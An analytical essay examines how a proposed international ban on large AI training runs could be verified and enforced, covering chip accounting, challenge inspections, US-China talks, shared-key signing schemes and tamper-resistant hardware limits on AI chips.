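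The accounts will also be least reliable for chips sold before the agreement began, which may have changed hands several times. China makes some of its own chips, so its government could try to falsify the records where they are made. Scher and colleagues concede that gathering chips at declared sites may not give enough assurance if a country sabotages its own search for chips.

Research into better training methods, which the MIRI draft also restricts, is even easier to hide than training. In a June 2026 paper, Scher examines how that restriction could be verified. He cites an analysis of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half were developed with less than 8 H100-equivalents, half the size at which a cluster must be declared. An enforcer could therefore keep improving its training methods while obeying every rule on chips.

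Scher lists 28 ways of checking, from sting operations to lie detectors. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best means of finding secret projects. For laboratories that have declared themselves, he favours automated review, in which an AI system reads all the code and reports only what looks forbidden. Inspectors would learn less about a laboratory's secrets than under whole-lab inspection, but they would have to be sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

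One of his proposals would make hidden research less useful. An enforcer might invent a better training method on a few secret chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to exploit it, and the largest clusters would be supervised. Inspectors could review every training run there and refuse any that used an unfamiliar method. A cheat would also struggle to find out which of its methods worked, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at larger scale, and only a big cluster can test for that. The proposal would not stop a government that also had a large secret data centre.

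Inspection of research will also get harder with time. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI, and any of them might reveal a secret project. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project will need chips and a capable model but very few people, so interviews and whistleblowers will be much less useful. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge and is unsure how easily states could verify a research ban.

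### Whether Washington or Beijing could block a challenge inspection

Challenge inspections are the natural response to a suspected secret site, but the MIRI draft gives the United States and China, its two strongest members, too much control over them. Article V lets parties conduct these inspections as described in Article X, but Article III requires the Council's approval, with no exception for a member whose own territory is in question. As Article III stands, either country could therefore block an inspection of itself by withholding its consent. A lawyer might argue that the consensus rule covers only "proactive" decisions and that approving an inspection is a reaction to evidence, but the draft's definitions do not settle the point.

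The drafters say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice "challenge inspections" of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal. The draft is weaker than the convention in the two countries where inspection matters most. However, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether a great power would admit the inspectors.

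The simplest fix is to take away the vote of the member under suspicion. But the Council has only two members, so the accuser would decide alone, and China could then demand to see one American site after another to spy. An annual quota on the inspections each member can demand would limit this abuse without restoring the suspected member's veto.

Removing the vote would not help if the two members cheated together, because neither would ask to inspect the other. The draft would also have to let other parties start an inspection, for instance if any five requested one. Five smaller states could not force their way into an American or Chinese data centre, but a refusal would at least warn everyone else.

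### Chinese regulators and military bases

Critics doubt that inspectors could get honest help in China, where regulators answer to the same Communist Party leadership that would have ordered any cheating. This matters less at declared sites, where inspectors can check for themselves. American officers counted the warheads on Russian missiles under New START, and inspectors in a Chinese laboratory would likewise read the logs and check the chips.

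The search for smaller clusters is more vulnerable to obstruction. Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to do much of it, using sales records, reporting laws and the police, while international inspectors oversee them. A government hiding a cluster could steer its own police away from it. The American government could do this too, although Congress, the courts and the press would make the secret harder to keep.

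Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. The host would give that consent before anyone suspected a particular site. It could still refuse to carry out a warrant, but it would have to do so openly.

Military sites are harder to inspect, because no government will let a rival's officers move freely around its bases. Moving the chips elsewhere would partly solve this problem. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice, and the MIRI draft already allows the technical body to make parties consolidate their chips at fewer locations. An army could run its AI systems in a separate building and let inspectors enter only that building.

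Inspectors would still have to trust that no chips remained in the closed part of the base. Measuring the base's electricity use would not rule them out. A thousand H100s, rated at 700 watts each, draw 0.7 megawatts before cooling, which could go unnoticed in a large base's ordinary consumption.

Even so, inspecting commercial laboratories would make a secret military project harder to start, because most of the chips and the best researchers are there, and inspectors would see them every day. A government that moved a thousand chips and fifty senior researchers to a closed base would have to explain why both had disappeared. It could avoid this by gathering chips and staff before the agreement began, which is a good reason to start the inventory early.

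### What governments and companies have agreed so far

The United States and China have started talking about AI, but neither has agreed to admit the other's inspectors. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

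Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance, a minor outlet, reported a broader agreement on AI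 safety, which remains unconfirmed (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

The incident channel resembles the notifications under New START without the inspections that confirmed them. Each government would decide what to report, so the channel could help with an accident that both wanted to contain but would be no use against an enforcer hiding a forbidden project.

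AI companies have gone further than governments in admitting outsiders. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI laboratories, and OpenAI promised a similar approach. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders could instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

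Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. By contrast, SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's permission to publish.

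UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's access to that of the resident inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. But unlike banks, which do not choose their regulators, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. Day to day, METR's position at Anthropic looks much like whole-lab inspection, and it shows that a leading laboratory can keep working while outsiders read its internal records. It is not mutual inspection, because METR does not represent a rival state and no Chinese laboratory has to accept the same terms.

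The negotiations also suggest that mutual inspection would be hard to agree on. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, although Anthropic later became more flexible. The companies could expect an American non-profit to keep most of what it saw confidential, but a Chinese inspector's job would be to report to Beijing.

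## The case for shared keys over restricted chips

An inspector who finds a forbidden training run can only report it, and by then the run may be over. Supporters of shared-key control would make an enforcer get permission first. A set number of separate key-holders (k out of n) would have to sign before a chip runs, a licence takes effect or a rule changes. If the United States and China each held one key to a large cluster and the chips needed both, neither could start a large run there alone.

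The strongest argument for shared keys is that a deadlock means a training run never starts. A suspicious government could prevent the run by declining to sign, without having to prove a violation, win a vote or threaten a strike. Under the MIRI draft agreement, by contrast, a cheating member of the Executive Council can block the response and keep training.

The idea of shared keys is older than the debate about a ban. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two institutes, Alpha and Beta, that give each other some control over how they use their technology. Its simplest example is a computer that needs passwords from several users before it will run a program. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the idea to training runs, which several parties could vote on or veto, and warns that a veto itself concentrates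 power.

### Signatures, secret sharing and k-of-n signing

A digital signature depends on a pair of numbers, called keys, that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file, the owner's computer reduces it to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the file, but not to sign a different file. Phones, for example, install new system software only if the manufacturer has signed it.

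For k-of-n signing, the chip stores n public keys and the number k. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out the check in a couple of dozen lines of code. The chip computes the hash of the new software and goes through the signatures that came with it, skipping signers not on its list and repeat signatures from the same signer. It tests the rest against the stored public keys and accepts the software as soon as signatures from k different signers have passed.

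Secret sharing divides one key among several people so that no single person has it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7. A dealer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of three holders one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One holder alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require k holders, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders so that a share gives no hint of the secret.

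To use a key split by secret sharing, someone has to combine the shares on a computer, and whoever runs that computer could copy the whole key. Rival governments would therefore do better with separate keys, as in k-of-n signing. Each government could still use secret sharing internally, dividing its own key among several offices so that no single official could sign for the country and losing one share would not destroy the key.

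Cryptographers have also developed ways to sign jointly without assembling the full key. Laud, Pankova and colleagues (2026) present several two-party methods in *SplitKey* and plan to submit them to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One produces signatures under ML-DSA, a standard designed to withstand quantum computers. That resistance matters for chips that stay in use for years, because a future quantum computer might work out the private keys from the public keys stored in the chips.

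### What the keys can lock

Key-holders could control a chip's operating licence, the rules it applies, or the models it runs.

An operating licence is a temporary permission for a chip to work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a budget of FLOP, after which it would need outside approval to continue. The paper identifies forged licences as the main risk. A chip without a licence could stop completely or become too slow for serious work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one scheme that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. Either way, a smuggler would gain little from a diverted chip. A licence can also cover a single large run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses chips that would need several signatures to begin frontier training.

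*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that an authority could permanently sign popular models as safe, so that chips could run them without a licence. Users would then apply for a licence mainly to develop new models, so the key-holders would have far fewer requests to judge.

The second thing to lock is the ruleset, the machine-readable rules that a chip's controls enforce. Researchers have proposed a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a device attached to an AI chip that verifies or limits how the chip is used. Its guarantee processor monitors the chip and applies the ruleset, which might forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Governments would approve the rules instead of each run. But an enforcer that could change the ruleset on its own could exempt its own chips with a single file, so every amendment must require the shared keys.

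Key-holders could also encrypt a model's weights (its parameters) so that no single holder can use the model. This would extend control to existing models, which the MIRI draft mostly leaves alone. In *flexHEG*, Davidad (David Dalrymple) proposes that certain new models should stay unusable until the developer has cryptographically shared them with every party to an agreement. An enforcer would then have much less reason to cheat by training such a model first, because it would not be the only holder.

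However, encrypted weights are harder to protect than a licence, because anyone who obtains one unencrypted copy no longer needs the keys. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that even the most advanced secure hardware now in use relies on dozens of components, and that compromising any one of them could expose the weights. A purpose-built module for holding weights is still only a proposal.

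An alternative is to divide a model's weights among several parties. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, tested how much training it takes to restore a model's performance when some of its weights are missing. Restoring performance was harder for systems trained by trial and error on video games than for image classifiers, and the type and position of the missing weights mattered more than their number. They concluded that splitting might work where training is very expensive. But the enforcers are the states with the most chips, so they could most easily rebuild the missing part.

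### Who can start a run and who can stop a chip

If k of n holders must sign, then n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block. With five holders, that ranges from one refusal when all five must sign to five refusals when one signature is enough.

The right number of required signatures depends on which abuse the designers fear. If everyone must sign before a large training run, no enforcer can train alone. But if everyone must sign to keep a chip working, any enforcer can shut down a rival's data centres by refusing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest reversing the rule for operating licences, so that a licence from any one of several major states would be enough. Those states would then all have to agree to disable anyone's chips.

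The drawback is that the licence becomes useless for punishing a major state, because China or the United States could keep signing for its own chips after everyone else had stopped. The off switch that the MIRI draft allows has the same limitation.

A sensible compromise is to apply both rules to the same chips. Any one approver's signature would be enough to use them for ordinary work, such as running approved models for hospitals and banks, while a large training run would need every approver's signature. A rival could then block the training run without being able to seriously damage the economy. This would work only if the hardware could reliably tell the two uses apart and resist tampering.

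Ansari expects many states to reject any scheme that lets one government disable chips remotely. Some proposals would divide that power among several jurisdictions, but Ansari finds that nobody has designed one in detail.

### Five key-holders and an alliance of three

Suppose five holders decide independently. Each has a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate request, whether from suspicion, politics or a failure to answer. Each also has a 10% chance of being corruptible, meaning it would sign a wrongful request. The table shows how often each kind of request would succeed.

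| Signatures needed | Refusals that block | Legitimate request succeeds | Wrongful request succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 59% | 0.001% |

Under unanimity, a legitimate request succeeds only if all five holders sign, so its chance of success is 0.9^5, or 59%. Under three-of-five, it also succeeds if one or two holders refuse. There are five ways for one holder to refuse and ten ways for two, so the chance is 0.9^5 + 5 × 0.9^4 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9^3 × 0.1^2, or 99.1%. The last column uses the same calculation, with each holder's chance of being corrupted in place of their chance of consenting.

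Unanimity looks better for approving a large training run under a ban, because a wrongly approved run might produce a superintelligence, while a developer whose medical model is wrongly refused can revise the request and try again. A majority makes more sense for keeping existing rules in force, because one absent or stubborn key holder should not be able to stop the world's AI chips.

But governments do not decide independently. Suppose three of the five are allies that always sign together, and the alliance has a 10% chance of approving a wrongful run. Under three-of-five, the alliance can approve a run alone, so the chance of wrongful approval rises from 0.9% to 10%. Under unanimity, the other two must also approve, so the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. That is still low, though it is a hundred times the 0.001% chance if all five decided independently.

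The alliance also makes three-of-five less reliable for legitimate requests. If the three allies refuse together, the other two cannot outvote them, so the success rate falls from 99.1% to 90%. If the allies have already decided to build the forbidden model, 10% is much too low an estimate of the chance that they approve it, because they hold all the signatures they need.

If any three of five key holders could approve a change, and the holders were the United States, Britain, Japan, China and India, China would see that the United States and two of its allies could act without it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. A majority could, for example, approve rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, or threaten to do so to make that country share its technology. Aarne and Petrie say a state needs at least n − k votes to protect itself,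 where n is the number of votes and k the number required for approval, but it actually needs n − k + 1. When three of five must sign, two refusals still leave three willing signers.

A unanimity rule would not stop the United States and China from cheating together if they held the only two keys. Giving a third key to a bloc of smaller states would help. Aarne and Petrie propose such a collective approver mainly to persuade those states to join, but it would also require Washington and Beijing to get consent from a party outside their scheme. The two superpowers would try to buy the bloc's key, so the bloc would have to guard it well.

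### How approvers would update the rules

A ruleset needs revision as AI changes and engineers find bugs. Aarne and Petrie describe a revision procedure they consider simple and workable. The approvers, the states or blocs that must sign any change, would probably be few and powerful. The manufacturer would put the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly, and every later update would need a signature from every approver.

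Each update would also expire, perhaps after three months. If the chip's owner had not installed a newer version by then, the device would lock. Without a deadline, an enforcer could avoid a stricter rule by never installing it. Aarne and Petrie think the first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly, and later ones could last longer.

With expiry, an approver could lock every chip by refusing to sign any replacement. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version without changing it.

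Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and a bloc of other states, and the current ruleset expires on 31 March. In February, the United States and the bloc ask for a lower training limit, but China refuses. The United States and the bloc can then extend the old ruleset, which keeps the old limit, or let all the chips lock, including their own. China cannot shut anyone down by itself, but the other two can threaten to withhold the extension until China agrees to the lower limit. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that two of the three approvers could hold the system hostage this way.

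This procedure favours whatever rules the parties start with. That suits a ban in one way, since a strict limit would stay in place until everyone agreed to relax it. However, a fixed limit in FLOP becomes less strict as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI relies on, a run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve after three years what took 2.7 × 10^25 at the start. The approver least worried about AI could then weaken the ban by refusing to lower the limit.

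Requiring different numbers of signatures for different changes could reduce this problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a small adjustment within an agreed range could need fewer signatures than a new version of the whole system. An AI ban could let a majority lower the training limit within bounds but require everyone's consent to raise it.

The limit should then have a floor, so that a hostile majority could not lower it to almost nothing. Aarne and Petrie discuss a permanent baseline ruleset that would always allow small computations, and compare it to a bill of rights. States could more easily accept losing their veto if the worst outcome were a return to this baseline. But Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early devices, and they doubt that major states would accept a long exclusion from frontier research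 even with it.

The three-month lifetime also leaves time to exploit a loophole. A data centre owner who found a way around the current ruleset could keep using that version until the deadline, even after the approvers had signed a correction. At the efficiency MIRI assumes, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, roughly 800 times the draft's limit.

Davidad would allow rule changes as often as every ten minutes, partly to respond to emergencies. The same data centre could perform only 6 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. But governments cannot meet every ten minutes, so they would have to automate their signatures or delegate them to officials on duty, and either would give a thief an easier target than a key in a vault. Fast updates are probably best kept for narrow emergency measures that governments have agreed in advance.

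### The approver that signs twice

Extensions also give an enforcer a way to cheat. If one signature is enough to extend an old ruleset, an approver could sign a stricter one with all the others, then secretly extend the old one for use in some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer ruleset existed, so the cheat would keep the looser limit while everyone else obeyed the stricter one.

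Aarne and Petrie offer several remedies, but none is complete. The simplest is to require more signatures for an extension, so that one approver cannot sign it alone. But requiring too many brings back the hostage problem, and an alliance with enough votes can still sign an extension in secret.

Another option is to use chips that can prove remotely which version they are running and can't return to an old one. Inspectors could then check every registered chip. But a government might claim that some chips had been lost in transit when it had moved them to a secret site. It could also delay installing the new version until its rivals had installed it, and would then briefly be the only party able to break the new rules.

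Aarne and Petrie's most ambitious remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor. The processor would give every signature a serial number or time stamp, record what it signed, and refuse to sign conflicting updates or extensions. They leave the details to further research. The remedy would also require proof that no government had kept a copy of its key outside the processor.

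Under any of these designs, a cheating approver risks exposure because the secret extension carries its signature. If a technician leaked the file, anyone with the approver's public key could confirm that the approver had signed it. An innocent approver would find it much harder to prove that it had not signed something. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, this would probably require evidence from every device that contains the private key.

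### A quorum that can change the quorum

An agreement might begin with two approvers and later admit others. Since the public keys are already in the chips, the parties need a way to change them without replacing the hardware. Davidad therefore wants "a quorum to change the quorum", so that the existing signers can approve a new list of signers or a new voting rule. A scheme that one country started alone could then gradually become multilateral. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same feature, with each update able to change who signs the next.

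The power to change the list of signers is the most dangerous one in the arrangement. Suppose a training run needs all five signatures, but three holders can change the list. Those three could remove the other two and then approve the run on their own. Any change to the list must therefore need at least as many signatures as the most sensitive action the list controls.

But if changing the list takes all five signatures, one lost key could freeze it permanently. If each holder had a 1% chance of losing its key in a given year, the chance of losing at least one of the five that year would be about 4.9%. Petrie and colleagues list stolen and deleted keys among the problems that still need work. Secret sharing within each government would make accidental loss less likely, but it would not stop a government from destroying its key on purpose.

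Davidad would also let an update permanently restrict what future updates can do. The parties could, for instance, promise never to block a certain kind of computation, and the chips would enforce that promise. But a mistake in a permanent rule could not be corrected. Aarne and Petrie add that it is hard to write a principle such as equal treatment of all states precisely enough for a processor to apply it. They think a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, would be easier to implement. That would not suit a ban whose limits have to tighten as training methods improve.

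### Two inspectors, two officers and the internet's root key

Nobody has built even a prototype of shared-key control for AI training. Ansari rated the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale and gave this one the lowest rating, "speculative". Nobody has settled who should sign, how to manage the keys, or what to do when a signatory does not respond.

The closest experiment with AI was much smaller. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by OpenMined, a non-profit, with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. OpenMined put an AI model and a set of biology questions inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, so that the company could not read the questions and the institute could not copy the model. The evaluation took under two hours. It showed that a government and a company can enforce joint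 terms for a test, but the model (GPT-2) and the questions were already public, so nobody had a reason to attack the enclave.

Article IV.2(b) of the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, requires written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector for larger training runs, which is already a two-of-two quorum on paper. Either inspector may refuse or demand changes, and both must check that the training code uses only permitted techniques. Once the run has started, the developer may make only small changes that the technical body has approved in advance.

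Requiring an on-site inspector's signature gives each superpower a real say over the other's runs, and the inspector can see more of what is being approved than an official with a key in a distant capital. But the chips work without the signature, so an American operator could start a run after the Chinese inspector had refused, and the inspector could only complain. With digital keys, a refusal would physically block the run, provided the hardware could not be bypassed.

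Nuclear weapons offer an older precedent. From the late 1950s, the United States stationed some of its nuclear weapons in Europe under dual-key arrangements with its allies. For the Thor missiles in Britain, a British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key before a launch. Elsewhere, control was sometimes looser than the rules implied. Some allied aircraft stood ready with American bombs loaded and little more than an American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off.

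In the 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites them as a precedent for requiring several parties' consent to a training run. They are a good technical precedent but a poor political one, because Washington controlled the codes. The locks restrained allies and rogue officers but gave no foreign government any control over the American president.

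Dual keys gave host governments a veto over only certain weapons on their own soil, and the United States had thousands of others that it could use alone. No nuclear power has given a rival a veto over its main forces, so a Chinese key to America's largest data centres would go well beyond any nuclear precedent.

The internet's root-key ceremonies are a better example of routine shared control. The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, has a master key that lets computers detect forged records. Secure devices at two American sites hold copies of it. To use the key, staff need at least three of the seven trusted volunteers assigned to the site. The volunteers come from different countries and meet about four times a year, and anyone can watch online.

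Even this friendly arrangement has had trouble. In 2020, one ceremony had to wait for a locksmith because a safe would not open. Soon afterwards, the pandemic prevented volunteers from travelling, so several posted their keys to staff, who signed enough material to last for months. The workaround was reasonable, but it gave a quorum of keys to the organisation that the volunteers were supposed to check. Under an AI ban, an enforcer could use a real or invented emergency to ask key holders to hand over their keys in the same way.

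Cryptocurrency wallets have faced more determined attackers. Many require several signatures to move money, yet thieves have stolen very large sums from them. In some cases, one company controlled enough of the keys that a single break-in let the thieves move the money. In others, the holders kept their keys safe but signed a transaction that was displayed falsely on their screens.

Approvers of AI rules could make the same mistake if they all relied on one company's software to show them what they were signing. Petrie and colleagues want the rules to be open source, so that chip owners can compile each update themselves. Approvers could also compile each update, using computers they had built separately, and refuse to sign unless the hashes of their compiled copies matched.

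## The case for hardware that applies the same limits to every party

With shared keys, governments still decide each case, and enough of them acting together can approve anything. Supporters of hardware limits would instead set a limit in advance, such as 10^24 FLOP, and build it into every AI chip. A chip in an American or Chinese government laboratory would then stop at the same point as one in Belgium.

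The best argument for applying the same hardware limits to every party is that they would block most of the ways an enforcer could exempt itself under the MIRI draft agreement. The chips would still stop even if the Director-General declared a project safe, the Executive Council failed to agree on a violation, or a military base turned inspectors away. The limits would also still apply to chips that a smuggler had sold or a government had reported lost.

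Equal limits would also help if an enforcer changed its mind. A new government can renounce a treaty much faster than it can remove the limits from 100,000 chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* counts this among the main advantages, because smaller states could then trust powerful states' promises about their future use of AI.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, starts from the premise that governments can impose safety rules only if they can be sure that no credible effort could break them. A superpower with unrestricted chips could make the most credible effort, so governments could not be sure of this if the limits exempted the enforcers.

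### The guarantee processor, the interlock and the enclosure

In a flexHEG, the guarantee processor sits beside the AI chip and its memory inside a secure enclosure, a casing that protects all three from physical interference.

Depending on the design, the guarantee processor can read the AI chip's memory, the instructions that reach it, its traffic with other chips, its performance counters and its power use. An operator would find it hard to falsify all of these consistently. The guarantee processor could also repeat a random part of a calculation and compare its answer with the AI chip's. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests making the guarantee processor powerful enough to check one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip.

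The guarantee processor can keep this data inside the enclosure and sign a short statement, for example that a model took less than 10^24 FLOP to train. A rival government would learn only that result, as it would from the shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.

The most robust version of the design adds an interlock, a component on the only path for data and instructions entering the AI chip. An operator might feed false readings to a processor that only monitors the chip from outside that path, but everything the chip receives would pass through the interlock. The interlock would also show how chips work together. A single chip multiplies matrices whether it is answering a question or training a model with 100,000 others, but the traffic between chips helps distinguish the two tasks.

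An interlock closer to the chip is harder to bypass but must handle data faster. An H100 exchanges about three terabytes a second with its own memory, but only 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider network. *Technical Options* therefore favours the network interface controller, the part that connects a server to the rest of its cluster. Amazon already fits its own controllers and uses them as a security boundary, so companies other than the chip designer can evidently replace this part.

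The kind of agreement determines how the enclosure must respond to tampering. If the device only has to prove what its owner has done, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because inspectors can later find signs of interference, as they can with a seal on a nuclear container. But a government openly leaving the agreement would not care about a broken seal. A device that enforces limits therefore needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the chip before anyone can reach the controls.

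One such enclosure has a fine conducting mesh in its walls. Breaking the mesh changes its electrical properties, which sensors detect. The device then erases its secret keys, so that nobody can use them to sign false statements, and permanently disables the AI chip. It could disable the chip by permanently altering thousands of tiny fuses inside it or by releasing a damaging surge from capacitors. A battery would keep the sensors running when the power was off.

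The designers would keep this self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Without this protection against the enforcers, a hostile approver could destroy a rival's chips with a software update.

Enclosures of this quality exist for much smaller and cooler devices. In April 2025, only four products on sale had the highest rating for physical security under FIPS 140, an American standard, and all of them protected cryptographic processors. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat. Researchers have defeated secure hardware in published tests, and according to *Technical Options*, a determined state could probably get past today's best enclosures.

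### A training cap, from counting to refusal

Suppose the ruleset forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A large run uses thousands of chips, so their interlocks have to combine their FLOP counts. *Technical Options* describes a way to do this.

Before the run, the operator switches off every chip long enough to clear its memory. When a chip restarts, its interlock creates a new session ID and sets its count of operations to zero. It then counts operations using the chip's performance counters, the code the chip executes or the power it draws.

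Whenever a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches a log of every chip whose work could have influenced that data, with a count of each chip's computation. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log and keeps the higher count for any chip that both logs list. The sum of the counts in the updated log is the most computation that could have gone into the data on the receiving chip.

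Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents the interlocks from counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in total. With a single running total, A's interlock would add the 3,000 it received to the 2,000 it already had and get 5,000. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

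In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the counts add up to 10^24 operations in just under three hours. The interlocks then block the flow of data, which halts the run without anyone having to notice a violation, prove it or agree on a response.

An operator could evade the cap by stopping just short of it, saving the half-trained model and reloading it as new data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor would attach a signed copy of the log to any model that left the system, so that the count resumed when the operator reloaded the model. If the operator removed the log, the interlocks would treat the model as data of unknown origin and admit a large amount of such data only if an auditor had certified its origin or the operator could show that it had existed for some months.

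The delay slows a patient cheat but doesn't stop one. *Technical Options* gives the example of a developer that wants to reach 10^27 FLOP under a cap of 10^26, with a three-month wait before it can reuse each result. It would need ten runs in a row with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (The paper counts ten waits and gets 30 months.)

The ruleset must also distinguish training a model from using it. If use counted toward the total for a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, a group of eight H100s answering users' questions would push that total past 10^24 in about five months. The interlocks would therefore have to exempt ordinary use, so they would need to detect when chips are adjusting a model's parameters. *Technical Options* lists this detection as a more advanced check, for engineers to develop after the basic count works.

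### How rivals could trust one device

China would not let an American guarantee processor control its chips unless it was confident that the processor had no back door, and the United States would require the same of a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie would start by publishing the designs so that experts from every country could examine them. The designs might build on open-source security projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra.

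Publishing the design might not be enough, because a skilled designer can hide a weakness that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards. Rival states could instead design the device together and make each engineer justify every choice to the others. Aarne and Petrie think joint design would be most useful for the enclosure, because reviewers have better methods for proving software correct than for proving an enclosure secure.

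If the rivals couldn't work together, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain one from each bloc and would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in the American processor would then be useless unless the Chinese one had a matching flaw. The part that compares the outputs would still need protection, so the device might have two nested enclosures, one built by each bloc.

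But either bloc could sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor produce a wrong answer. Countries outside the two blocs would also have to trust them not to collude, and collusion is one of the dangers that equal hardware is meant to remove. A third processor from a group of smaller states would help if all three answers had to match, but if two were enough, Washington and Beijing could override the third.

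Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips. The United States and China would each have every reason to make the enclosures on the other's chips as strong as possible. This wouldn't work for guarantee processors, because the bloc that built them could hide a flaw in them that let it restrict its rival's chips.

### Checking the factory

A sound design is of little use if the factory secretly builds something else. Aarne and Petrie would station representatives of each major bloc at every production site and lock the machines so that they could produce only the approved design. Someone other than the manufacturer would test each guarantee processor at a randomly chosen site. Aarne and Petrie would publish these procedures, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway.

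Inspectors would then take about one finished device in 1,000 for more thorough tests. They would try to trigger the self-destruct mechanism and compare detailed images of the chip with the design. If a factory had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of sampling at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The chance would be 95% for 3,000 compromised devices but only 10% for 100.

Sampling at this rate is therefore a weak check by itself. A thousand unrestricted H100s are enough to break the MIRI limit, and the sample would miss more than a third of batches that size. The formula also assumes that testers always recognise a compromised device. If they recognised only half of these devices, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would fall to 39%.

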